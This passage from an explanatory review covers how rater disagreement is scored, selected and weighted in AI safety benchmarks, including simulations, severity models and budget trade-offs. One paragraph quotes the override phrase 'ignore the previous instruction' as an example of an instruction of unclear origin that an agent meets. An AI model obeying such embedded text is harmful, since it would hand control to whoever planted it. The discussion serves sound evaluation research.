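# Using rater disagreement to build and report contested-case subsets of safety benchmarks

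## Safety labels, rater disagreement and three ways to treat contested items

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test cases for measuring how well an AI system recognises harmful material or avoids producing it. Each test case, or item, may be a prompt, a prompt with its response, or a record of the actions an AI agent took. Several human raters judge whether each item is safe, and on some items they disagree. The benchmark's builders can remove those items, report them as a separate group, or give them more or less weight in the total score. This choice can change which system scores highest, and it depends on whether one sees the disagreement as rater error or as real differences of opinion about harm.

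### From votes to scores

Builders first collect items and write a policy, the instructions that define what counts as unsafe. They give each item to several raters and combine the votes into a gold label, the single label the benchmark treats as correct. Majority vote is the usual rule, although some teams send unsettled items to an adjudicator. The choice of rule can change the results considerably. In *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian-language test of models against professional codes of ethics, the rate calculated from human labels on one set of 660 elements was 13.6% with the adjudicator's labels and 18.9% with the majority vote of three raters.

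The next step depends on the kind of system under test. A guard model is a classifier that screens prompts or responses for harmful content. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes two widely used ones. WildGuard classifies the harmfulness of prompts and responses and whether a response is a refusal, while Llama Guard 3 outputs "safe" or "unsafe" along with the categories violated. A judge is a language model that an evaluator uses to decide whether an item is safe, so it produces the same sort of verdict. Evaluators score both kinds of system by comparing their verdicts with the gold labels. If three of five raters called an item unsafe, a guard model that outputs "safe" is marked wrong, even though two raters gave the same answer.

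A chat model's responses are new text with no gold labels, so each one has to be judged. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, sends a chat model single prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. A group of language models trained for the purpose marks whether each response violates the benchmark's standard, and people rate a small percentage of the responses to check those verdicts. The chat model then receives a grade from Poor to Excellent.

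Raters may disagree about whether a prompt to a chat model is a harmful request, and also about whether a particular response to it is harmful. Disagreement about prompts can be a poor guide to which responses will be hard to judge. For example, raters who disagree about whether a question about picking locks is harmful may all accept a polite refusal as safe.

Automated judges need to be checked against human raters, who also disagree with one another. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests model bias in requests that would shift power, had five raters label 60 transcripts, with three raters per transcript, and used the majority vote as the gold label. The judge agreed so poorly with those labels on harmfulness that the team left harmfulness out of its results. Judging refusals went better in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), where WildGuard matched the majority of three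 human raters on 89.5% of responses, close to the 89.7–95.3% on which the raters agreed with one another. In some of the mismatches, WildGuard marked the response as a refusal while the raters were split.

### Scoring disagreement on a single item

A disagreement score measures how much the ratings of a single item differ. Let K be the number of ratings on the item, k the number of "unsafe" votes, and p = k/K. The table gives four common scores for five raters. For the standard deviation, "safe" is coded as 0 and "unsafe" as 1, r is a single rating, and r̄ is the item's mean rating.

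| Score | Formula | 5–0 | 4–1 | 3–2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority share | min(k, K − k) / K | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Pairwise disagreement | k(K − k) / (K(K − 1)/2) | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Entropy (bits) | −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) | 0 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Standard deviation | √(Σ(r − r̄)² / (K − 1)) | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

The minority share is the fraction of raters outside the majority. Pairwise disagreement is the fraction of rater pairs who gave different labels. For example, five raters form ten pairs, and a lone dissenter belongs to four of them. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) shows that if raters vote independently, this fraction is an unbiased estimate of 2p(1 − p), where p now stands for the probability that a rater votes "unsafe". Entropy measures uncertainty about a randomly chosen rater's vote and reaches 1 bit at an even split.

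An item is contested if its score passes a set threshold and clear if it falls below. All four scores put the three vote patterns in the same order, so with five raters and two labels, the threshold only determines whether contested items include 4–1 votes or just 3–2 votes. The scores differ in their spacing, which matters when they are used as weights. A 4–1 item would count half as much as a 3–2 item under minority share, two thirds as much under pairwise disagreement and about three quarters as much under entropy. *A Collaborative Content Moderation Framework for Toxicity Detection* (2024) rejects entropy because its values lie too close together on highly divided comments, and instead uses the distance between the average vote and 0.5.

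When items have different numbers of raters, the same threshold can select different items depending on the disagreement formula. For example, a 2–1 vote has a higher pairwise disagreement than a 3–2 vote (0.67 versus 0.60), but its minority share (0.33) and entropy (0.92) are lower.

On a graded scale, the size of a disagreement matters as well as its frequency. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) measures disagreement by the variance of an item's ratings, which is the square of the standard deviation. If five raters score harm from 1 to 5, ratings of 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2 have a standard deviation of 0.55, while ratings of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 5 have one of 1.79. One distant rating therefore produces a higher score than a near-even split between neighbouring grades. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests judgments of medical urgency on four levels, also gives larger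 disagreements more weight, because its threshold uses the average squared distance between pairs of raters. Its raters can also choose a boundary between two levels, which counts as agreeing with both. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), raters chose between two responses on five grades of preference. The paper computes entropy on all five grades and again after merging "strong" and "slight" preferences, so that the second version ignores differences in strength between raters who prefer the same response.

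### Why a dataset-wide figure cannot select items

Papers that introduce datasets often report Krippendorff's alpha, which measures rater agreement across the whole dataset. Its formula is α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement within items and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the same votes were randomly assigned to items. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

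The formula cannot measure disagreement on a single item. The pool of votes then consists only of that item's own votes, so Dₒ and Dₑ are equal and alpha is 0 for both a 4–1 vote and a 3–2 vote. For a 5–0 vote, both terms are 0 and alpha is undefined. The alpha of a whole set doesn't identify which items are contested either. Brynjólfsson and colleagues give an example in which four raters decide which of ten pieces of text to black out for privacy. They are unanimous on five pieces and split 2–2 on the other five, which gives an alpha of 0.286 for the set.

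Calculating alpha separately for each type of item does not solve the problem either. In the same example, pairwise disagreement is 0.33 on text that people must always redact and 0.13 on harmless text, but alpha is only slightly higher for the harmless text, at 0.30 against 0.22. When nearly all votes fall on one label, the expected disagreement shrinks, which lowers the coefficient. *TenetBench* contains an extreme case with kappa, a related coefficient. One label made up 98.2% of the ratings on a scale of task quality, and kappa was 0.000 even though every pair of raters agreed at least 94.9% of the time. Safety datasets with few unsafe items are prone to the same effect. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that these coefficients also do not distinguish ambiguous items from unreliable raters.

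### Where disagreement comes from

Item-level scores show where raters disagree but not why. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, name three causes of disagreement: operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. They looked for these in DICES, a dataset of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people rated for safety. For each rater, they trained a small model that predicts the rater's labels from concepts in the text, such as "model: changing the subject". They then compared the rules these models learned with rules learned from experts' gold labels.

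An operational failure occurs when a rater misunderstands the task or makes a slip in carrying it out. For example, some DICES raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful, although their task was to judge the chatbot's response. The remedy is better training and quality control. Policy ambiguity occurs when the instructions can be read in more than one way. Other raters marked a response unsafe because the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The policy was unclear about whether that was good enough, so the instructions need clarifying.

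Value pluralism means that raters hold different views about what is harmful. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot replied warmly before changing the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial raters as a group considered this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age caused the difference, and they recommend deliberating about whose views to include. They also concede that ambiguity and pluralism overlap, since clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between values. Their examples show this overlap, because changing the subject appears in both the ambiguity example and this one, which counts as pluralism because the dissenters share an age group. The method shows which features of a text are associated with a rater's vote, but not the rater's reasons.

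Missing context also causes raters to disagree. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), which classifies annotation problems using 132 publications and ten interviews, distinguishes ambiguous instructions from "impossibility", where an item does not contain enough information to decide. Rewriting the policy does not help with such items, so the builder has to process the data again or drop them. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example that matters for agents. The words "ignore the previous instruction" may be a user's command or a quotation inside a document, and a rater who cannot see where they came from cannot tell whether the agent should have obeyed.

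Raters also give reasons that no policy category covers. In *Just a Strange Pic*, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) collected 5,372 comments from people who rated AI-generated images for harm. Many commented on distorted faces, poor image quality or a mismatch between the image and its prompt. One rater found a picture of red paint frightening because most people would take it for blood.

There is little evidence on how much each cause contributes, but *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, offers some. Its raters initially gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. They then reviewed their disagreements. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, they agreed on at least 72% of comments for every question. They classed most of the remaining disagreements as subjective.

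Asking the same raters twice is another way to separate noise from lasting differences. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that τ, a measure of persistent disagreement, is twice the difference between the chance that two different raters disagree on an item and the chance that one rater, asked twice, gives two different answers. If half of the rater pool always votes "unsafe" and half always votes "safe", two random raters disagree half the time and nobody changes an answer, so τ is 1. If every rater guesses at random, both chances are one half and τ is 0. Five votes would most often split 3–2 in either case. Few projects collect the repeat ratings needed to distinguish the two. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported asking raters twice. Xu and Jurgens cite the same study's finding that raters gave inconsistent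 answers about 25% of the time across four tasks.

Language models used in place of human raters also disagree. Oesterling and colleagues had five models (two versions of GPT-4o and three Qwen models) label responses from BeaverTails, a large public safety dataset. Every pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of items in the subset about drugs and weapons. Items with near-maximal entropy include a response giving the usual price of bribing a referee at a girls' soccer match, which BeaverTails labels safe, and one giving what a cartel's drug mule earns, which it labels unsafe. The prompt asked only for "safe" or "unsafe" and gave no detailed policy, so fuller instructions might have reduced the conflict. The team extrapolates from these rates to estimate that relabelling BeaverTails with different people could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels. This estimate relies on earlier findings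 that models disagree less than people do.

Models also tend to disagree where people do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with human raters on general text-labelling tasks. In the more reliable studies, the models' agreement with a held-out human rater fell from about 0.89 on clear texts to 0.66 on ambiguous ones. The models also disagreed more with one another on the ambiguous texts.

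### Disagreement as error and disagreement as information

On one view, each item has a correct label and disagreement is error to be reduced. The statistical tradition that began with Dawid and Skene in 1979 formalises this: a model assumes one hidden true label per item, estimates each rater's error rates from the pattern of votes, and infers the most probable label. This view suits safety labelling because a policy is a rule, and a rater who misreads it has made a mistake rather than expressed a different view of harm. The corrections in *ToxiREX* and the inconsistency of individual raters indicate that a good part of raw disagreement is error of this kind. There is also a practical need for single labels. Several people whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous, yet they still had to produce one gold label for later use.

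On the other view, disagreement is information, and a majority vote discards it. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that comments on which raters disagreed still helped train offensive-language detectors, which random labels would not do. *PluriHarms* (2026) warns that averaging away disagreement leaves AI systems with a narrow set of values. A minority may also be right on the facts. In medicine, according to *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), widely scattered ratings can point to a hazard that only some experts noticed. Even unanimous labels can be wrong because, as Harvey and colleagues stress, raters can all misread an instruction in the same way.

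Xu and Jurgens, who favour the second view, acknowledge that observed disagreement may mix differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue. The two camps disagree about whether the policy settles the item. If it does, a dissenting vote is a mistake, even a sincere one. If it does not, or if the benchmark is meant to represent what a population considers harmful, the gold label on a 3–2 item shows only which view was more common among the raters who happened to label it.

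### Filtering, separating and weighting

Consensus filtering removes items on which raters did not agree enough. The score on the remaining items measures how often a system matches a verdict that people largely share. Teams also filter when they check a judge. *MA-Bench* (2026), for example, excluded 26 items with a 2–2 expert vote when measuring the judge's agreement with the experts. Filtering suits the error view and is the natural treatment for items with missing context, but it does not show how a system behaves on the removed items.

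A builder who separates contested items keeps them in the benchmark but scores them as their own subset. This shows whether a system that does well on clear items also does well where raters disagree. The score on the contested subset is harder to interpret, because its gold labels are the least certain in the benchmark.

Disagreement weighting keeps a single total but multiplies each item's result by a weight that depends on its disagreement score. The total is Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ, where sᵢ is 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise, and wᵢ is the item's weight. The builder's choice of weights determines how much contested items count toward the total, which may differ from their natural share, the proportion of contested items in the material before any selection. Someone who regards disagreement as error has reason to give contested items less weight, since their gold labels are more likely to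 be wrong, while someone who wants to stress the cases where judgment is hardest would give them more.

The treatment of contested items can change which system ranks first. In a made-up example, 200 of 1,000 items are contested. System A is correct on 95% of clear items and 50% of contested ones, while system B is correct on 90% and 70%. Both score 86% overall. Filtering out the contested items puts A ahead, 95% to 90%, and doubling their weight puts B ahead, 83% to 80%. If the clear and contested scores are reported separately, a reader who also knows the share of items that are contested can calculate both the filtered score and the doubled-weight total. A reader who has only the weighted total cannot recover the two separate scores.

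## Calculation and simulation: how reliably a few ratings identify a contested item

A disagreement score describes only the few raters who saw an item, but a benchmark builder usually wants to know p, the share of the whole rater pool that would call the item unsafe. Five raters are a small sample of that pool. They will sometimes split 3–2 on an item where 90% of the pool would agree, and sometimes vote unanimously on an item that divides the pool in half.

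### Clear items with split votes

Suppose the builder draws five raters at random from the pool for each item, and a share p of the pool would vote "unsafe" on a given item. The chance of exactly three "unsafe" votes is 10p³(1 − p)², and the chance of exactly two is 10p²(1 − p)³. The chance of a 3–2 vote in either direction is their sum, 10p²(1 − p)². With three raters, the chance of a 2–1 vote in either direction is 3p(1 − p).

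Suppose there are 1,000 items. On 800 of them, nine tenths of the pool agree, so p is 0.1 or 0.9. On the other 200, the pool divides evenly, so p is 0.5. Here "clear" and "divided" describe the pool, not the five votes on an item. A clear item splits 3–2 with probability 0.081 and a divided item with probability 0.625. The 3–2 group therefore contains about 65 clear items and 125 divided ones. About 75 divided items do not split 3–2, including 12 or 13 on which all five raters agree.

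With three raters, the items that split 2–1 include 216 clear items and 150 divided ones, so most of the "contested" subset is clear. The table shows other cases.

| Ratings per item | Votes counted as contested | Clear items selected | Divided items selected | Divided share of the subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2–1 | 216 | 150 | 41% |
| 5 | 3–2 | 65 | 125 | 66% |
| 5 | 3–2 or 4–1 | 328 | 188 | 36% |
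| 10 | 5–5 or 6–4 | 10 | 131 | 93% |
| 20 | 10–10 to 12–8 | fewer than 1 | 147 | over 99% |

Lowering the threshold to include 4–1 votes catches nearly all the divided items, but it adds so many clear ones that divided items make up a smaller share of the subset than with three raters. If the cut-off stays at a 40% minority, going from five ratings to ten removes most of the clear items.

These figures depend on how many items are divided and how clear the others are. If only 50 of the 1,000 items were divided, the 3–2 group would hold 77 clear items and 31 divided ones. If four fifths of the pool agreed on each clear item instead of nine tenths, 205 of the 800 clear items would split 3–2.

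*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) fitted a distribution of p to the Stanford toxicity dataset of 107,620 social media comments. The distribution spreads broadly from 0 to 1, so real items do not fall into two groups. If p were spread evenly, only 37% of the items with a 3–2 vote would have a p between 0.4 and 0.6. On another 12%, more than four fifths of the pool would give the same rating.

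### Rating the selected items again

Suppose the builder sends the 190 items of the 3–2 group to five new raters. Only about 83 items will split 3–2 again, and the average minority share will fall from 0.40 to about 0.24, even though nobody in the pool has changed their mind. This is regression to the mean. The builder picked items whose first votes were unusually divided, and part of that division was chance that does not repeat. For the same reason, the average minority share on items that were unanimous in the first round will rise from 0 to about 0.10.

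Because of this effect, a team that rewrites its policy to reduce disagreement and then re-rates only the contested items will see agreement rise even if the new wording makes no difference. To find out whether the wording helped, the team would also need to re-rate some of the contested items under the old policy.

Selection also makes the labels less reliable. Once five votes have split 3–2, the chance that the majority voted "unsafe" is 10p³(1 − p)² divided by 10p²(1 − p)², which is p. The majority of five is therefore no more reliable than one random rater's vote. On a clear item, the gold label goes against the pool's majority 10% of the time, whereas a majority of five new votes would do so only 0.9% of the time. Among the 65 clear items in the group, that means six or seven wrong labels instead of fewer than one. A guard model that always agreed with the pool's majority would be marked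 wrong on those items because of label errors.

The remedy is to use one set of ratings to select items and another to label them. In the example this requires 950 ratings beyond the original 5,000, because only the selected items need new votes. A builder could use the new votes to select more strictly. Keeping only items that split 3–2 in both rounds would leave about 5 clear items and 78 divided ones, but labeling them would then require a third set of votes. New votes do not produce a better label for the divided items, because neither answer has a majority in the pool, and this limits the score that any system can reach.

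### Disagreement that persists with more raters

As an item collects more ratings, splits due to chance become rarer, while real divisions in the rater pool remain. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, used this difference to tell chance splits from real divisions. They studied natural language inference, in which a rater reads one sentence and judges how likely it makes a second sentence true. Fifty crowdworkers used a slider to rate each of 500 sentence pairs from five existing datasets. After the researchers removed unreliable raters and unusable answers, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

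For each pair, the study set aside ten ratings and fitted two statistical models to the rest. One was a single bell curve, the shape expected from random scatter around one true answer. The other could use several bell curves, one for each cluster of opinion. Clusters that arose by chance in the sample would not help predict the ten ratings set aside. Where the two models differed, the one with several clusters usually predicted those ratings better. On 20% of the pairs, a second cluster carried more than a fifth of the weight, and more than two sizeable clusters were rare. Most pairs still showed a consensus around one answer.

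So new raters from the same pool reproduced many of the divisions. But each person rated a pair only once, so the study does not show whether individuals would repeat their own answers. Judging inference between sentences is also a different task from judging harm, so the 20% is not an estimate for safety items.

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also tested whether disagreement came from missing context. They showed raters single words, sentences or a paragraph, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 to 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts take more effort to rate, which could explain part of the increase. But random inattention would not create clusters of opinion, and their measure of clustering also rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences, then stayed level for paragraphs. They suggest that people fall back on a shared default reading when they have little context, and that more context gives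 them more to interpret differently. In safety work, context such as the origin of an instruction can settle a case, but a builder cannot assume that adding text always will.

Even a precise estimate of p does not show whether an item is ambiguous, because most raters may settle on the same reading of a text that allows two. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) describes one such item, on which 82 of 100 raters agreed that technological advancement implies advancement in electronics, although other kinds of technology exist. Five raters drawn from that pool would be unanimous 37% of the time.

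Conversely, some splits reflect the raters more than the item. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examines 300 labels that three workers gave to 100 texts and attributes 31% of the labels to inherent ambiguity. It traces other disagreements to missing context and to the difficulty of the task, since some workers seemed more alert to subtle cues than others.

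### Strict and lenient raters

The binomial calculation assumes a new random draw of raters for every item. Many projects instead use a small fixed panel, so one person's habits affect every item. Suppose two of three raters behave like the pool and call a clearly safe item unsafe 10% of the time, while the third does so 60% of the time. The chance of a 2–1 vote on such an item is then 67%, compared with 27% if all three behaved like the pool. The strict rater makes most of the clearly safe items look contested, and adding more items does not reduce this effect.

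*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports a pattern of this kind among specialists. Three psychiatrists rated 360 language model responses to invented mental health prompts. They used five-point scales for eight factors, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm, after a 90-minute session to align their use of the scales. Agreement was poor on every factor. Psychiatrists A, B and C gave average ratings of 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64. A's rating was higher than C's in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%.

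The largest gap was on boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the limits of what an AI can do. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), while A used grades 3, 4 and 5. Of the 170 responses that A graded 4, C graded 163 a 2. A rule that treats a response as contested whenever raters differ would therefore select at least 92% of the responses, and would barely help identify which ones were hard to judge.

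C said in an interview that a response earned a high grade only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. Jafari and colleagues argue that both positions are clinically defensible, that further adjudication would force one expert to give up a professional philosophy, and that averaging the two produces a standard nobody holds. Given their interviews, error is an unlikely explanation for this gap. But a benchmark's builders could set a policy on whether an explicit reminder is required, and they would have to decide that anyway. The dispute is about one rule, so it makes more sense to report it once than to count it as 332 contested items.

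Some kinds of content divided the three raters more than others, so the raters' general habits don't explain all the disagreement in the study. The average distance of ratings from their mean was 0.598 for responses that might support suicidal thoughts and 0.461 for those that might punish behaviour linked to ADHD, a difference of 0.137 (95% interval 0.024 to 0.256). With only three experts, who rated each response once, the study cannot show how consistent each of them was or how common their views are among psychiatrists.

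### Correcting for severity

A simple correction compares each rating with the rater's own average. On boundaries, A's average was 3.82 and C's was 2.13. When A gives a 4 and C gives a 2, the raw ratings are two points apart, but each is within 0.2 of that rater's average, so the two hardly disagree after the correction. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski used this type of correction and also rescaled each rater's spread. They acknowledge that a rater who happened to receive mostly harmful items will look strict, and the correction will wrongly pull those ratings down.

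A many-facet Rasch model deals with this by estimating the items and the raters together. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (2020) applied it to social media comments that raters judged on ten questions, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. For each comment, question and rater, the model is

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here Pₖ is the probability that the rater chooses grade k, and Pₖ₋₁ is the probability of the grade below it. θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ is the difficulty of the question, α is the severity of the rater, and τₖ is the extra difficulty of reaching grade k. A rater with a high α needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful, so a rater who flags a lot of comments has a low α.

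With one safe-or-unsafe question, δ and τ can be set to zero, and the formula becomes log(P / (1 − P)) = θ − α, where P is the probability of an "unsafe" vote. If the average rater has an α of 0, the strict rater in the example above, who flags 60% of items that others flag 10% of the time, has an α of about −2.6. The model compares the number of "unsafe" votes on an item with the number expected from those particular raters. One "unsafe" vote from three average raters implies that an average rater would flag the item 33% of the time, but if the strict rater is one of the three, the estimate falls to 15%. A builder can then select items whose corrected probability is close to one half, instead of counting raw splits.

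The correction needs a stable identifier for each rater, enough ratings per person to estimate α, and raters whose items overlap. It also assumes that a rater is equally severe about everything. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) tested this assumption for nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and placed them on a scale calibrated with the ratings of 11,143 people. All nine flagged content more readily than the median human rater, so a panel that mixes people and models would contain some disagreement caused by this difference in severity.

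Their severity also varied with the material. Sachdeva and Boudol estimated a separate adjustment for each pairing of a model with a group targeted by the comments, and 82 of 126 were statistically significant. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted. The order of the questions also mattered for the four least capable models. Adjusting for a single severity figure per rater would not remove these patterns, which could make items look contested when they are not.

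The psychiatrists' ratings raise a similar difficulty. C was the strictest on boundaries but gave the highest ratings on the two harm factors. Jafari and colleagues interpret this as consistent strictness, because they take a high number on those factors to mean more harm. But they also describe 5 as the best grade on every factor. If that description is right, C was strict about boundaries and lenient about harm, and a single α for both would fit C badly.

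Differences in raters' overall severity do not always matter much. In *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (Kellert, Kondury and colleagues, 2026), four students graded 6,323 answers to questions about COVID-19. Differences between the students' average grades accounted for 1.1% of the variance in the scores, and differences between questions for 33.7%, so correcting for severity would have changed little in this dataset. The figures do not quite show that the questions drove the disagreement, as the paper concludes, because a question that most people answer wrongly also raises the variance between questions. A benchmark builder can run the same variance breakdown before deciding whether to use a severity model.

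### How to divide a budget between items and ratings

More ratings per item help to identify contested items but leave money for fewer items. The statistical literature covers how to choose the number of items (N) and ratings per item (K), under a fixed budget of N × K ratings, so that a test reliably detects which of two models is better. Finding contested items is a different problem, but the same ratings usually have to serve both purposes.

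The main line of work began with *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a simulator that generates ratings from a human pool and two artificial models. Model A draws its answers from the same distribution as the people. Model B is a copy of A with some noise added, so A is better by design. The simulator repeats the comparison many times to see whether a test of a given size would detect the difference. It reports a p-value (unrelated to the p used above), which is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two models were equally good. A value below 0.05 counts as significant.

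Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted the simulator to seven datasets with graded ratings and found that five to ten ratings per item were not enough for many common metrics. With 1,000 items, a comparison of average ratings needed at least 25 raters per item. When the metric counted only the items on which A came closer to the human average, adding items helped more than adding raters. *Forest vs Tree* extended the method to categories such as "safe" and "unsafe" and found a similar dependence on the metric. In its simulations of three safety-related datasets, one or two ratings per item worked best for accuracy against the majority label, while 80 to 140 worked best for the distance between whole distributions of votes.

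These studies treated every rating as independent, as if a new person judged each item. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption and resampled the actual votes in three datasets instead of drawing votes from a fitted formula. In the chatbot safety dataset DICES, every rater judged every conversation. In the Stanford toxicity dataset, the same raters labelled batches of 20 comments. The third dataset, D3code, has 4,554 items rated for offensiveness by people in 21 countries.

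For DICES, the simulations resampled votes by drawing a set of conversations and a set of raters, then using each rater's votes on all the conversations drawn, so a strict rater stayed strict throughout. For the toxicity data, they drew whole batches and then raters within each batch. For comparison, they also drew raters separately for each item, which breaks the link between one person's votes on different items. Budgets ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 100 ratings per item, and each simulation ran 1,000 times.

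The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result when the noise altered 30% of model B's answers. The number in brackets is the K with the lowest p-value at that budget.

| Metric | DICES, raters tracked | DICES, not tracked | Toxicity, raters tracked | Toxicity, not tracked | D3code, not tracked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) | 2,500 (1) | 500 (1) | 10,000 (100) |
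| Precision | none | 50,000 (1) | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (1) | 25,000 (1) |
| Recall | 2,500 (40) | 2,500 (40) | 2,500 (1) | 500 (1) | 5,000 (1) |
| F1 score | 2,500 (40) | 2,500 (40) | 1,000 (1) | 500 (1) | 2,500 (9) |
| Mean absolute difference | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (20) | 500 (9) | 1,000 (100) |
| Wins | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (100) | 2,500 (4) | 500 (4) | 1,000 (100) |
| KL divergence | 2,500 (100) | 2,500 (100) | 2,500 (40) | 500 (1) | 2,500 (100) |
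| Jensen–Shannon distance | 1,000 (100) | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (10) | 500 (10) | 1,000 (60) |

The first four metrics reduce the votes on each item to the most common label. Precision measures how many of the items given a label should have it, recall measures how many of the items that should have a label receive it, and F1 combines the two. The mean absolute difference, KL divergence and Jensen–Shannon distance compare the full distributions of votes. Wins counts the items on which one model's distribution is closer to the human distribution. On DICES and D3code, most metrics that use distributions needed 1,000 ratings, while those based on the most common label needed at least 2,500.

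Tracking raters made significance harder to reach. On the toxicity data, the required budget doubled for some metrics and grew fivefold for others. On DICES, the budgets in the table mostly stayed the same, but the p-value for accuracy at 5,000 ratings was 0.045 with tracking and 0.019 without it. The gap widened when the noise altered only 20% of the answers. Accuracy then needed 25,000 ratings without tracking, and with tracking even 50,000 were not enough. Tracking also raised the budget for F1 from 5,000 to 50,000. A hundred votes from people who each judge many items carry less information than a hundred votes from a hundred different people, because each person's habits affect several votes. Ignoring this leads to too much confidence that one model beats another.

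The low budgets for the toxicity data may be unreliable because each comment has only about five real ratings, so a simulation with 20 ratings per comment repeats the same few votes. When Pandita and colleagues cut DICES to five raters, its results became similar to those for toxicity, and they suggest that the small number of raters may be the reason. The DICES columns are probably the better guide for a benchmark with a large and varied pool of raters.

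The advice to builders is less settled than summaries of this work suggest. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more items for measuring accuracy against the majority, and often more than ten raters per item for capturing the range of opinion. The advice on range of opinion holds up well on DICES and D3code, but the advice on accuracy does not. For accuracy on DICES, *Forest vs Tree* found 1,000 ratings sufficient, with one rating per item, while the resampling study needed 5,000 and did best with 40 per item. This difference appears even when raters are not tracked, so it must come from other changes, such as using real votes instead of a fitted distribution or adding the noise differently.

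Evidence from outside this group favours more items, at least when K is small. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rankings of machine translation systems were consistently more stable when each document got one rating than when half as many documents got two each. This is compatible with the DICES results, since moving from one rating to two is a much smaller step than moving to 40. It suggests that a builder who only wants to rank systems should spread ratings over more documents rather than collect a second rating for each. Two ratings are also far too few to identify contested items.

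### What perturbed models leave out

Some designs that are efficient in these simulations have too few items for a real safety benchmark. With 100 ratings per item, a budget of 1,000 ratings allows only ten items. Ten are enough in the simulation because the noise affects every kind of item equally, so any ten items reveal it. Ten real items could not cover a dozen hazard categories, and a model that failed only on questions about self-harm might pass all of them.

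Real models also differ from one another in ways that random noise does not reproduce. One guard model may flag too much and another too little, or both may do well except on slang. Homan and colleagues state that their simulator is not meant to capture the complexity of real predictions. *Forest vs Tree* tried only one type of noise and did not check its results against newly collected data because its team could not afford to collect any. The artificial models also give K answers to each item, as a crowd would, whereas a guard model normally gives one. The budgets are therefore rough guides, and are probably too low for comparing two good systems whose answers differ on far fewer than 30% of items.

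The most serious limitation for contested subsets is that the simulations add noise to Model B evenly across clear and divided items, so they cannot show whether real systems differ more where people disagree. Their sample sizes also refer to the whole test set, while a contested subset may be a fifth of it. On the 190 items in the 3–2 group, an accuracy near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about ±7 percentage points, which does not account for wrong labels or for raters who judged many of the items.

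## Surveys of benchmark practice: what is lost when contested items are removed

Five ratings per item are too few to identify contested items reliably, but benchmark teams often have to work with five or fewer. The four benchmarks described here have two to five human ratings for each checked item. Their rules for handling disagreement range from one that removes hardly any items to one that sets aside more than a quarter.

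### What four benchmarks removed

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HATECHECK*, a test for hate speech classifiers, starting from 3,901 short texts. They labelled each text when they wrote it, and five raters from a trained group of ten then checked the label. At least four of the five agreed with it on 3,879 texts. The team removed the other 22 and every text generated from the same templates, 173 texts in total, which left 3,728. This rule would also remove a text on which all five raters chose the opposite label, because it counts only agreement with the original label.

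The team avoided most contested material before anyone rated a text. It started with 59 kinds of content that a classifier should handle and kept 29. It dropped some because the literature and its interviews with anti-hate organisations showed no broad consensus on them. Humour was one of these, because whether a joke is hateful depends heavily on the values of the person judging it. The 22 disputed texts make up only 0.6% of the set, but this is a poor measure of how often people disagree about hate speech, since the team wrote the texts to be clear.

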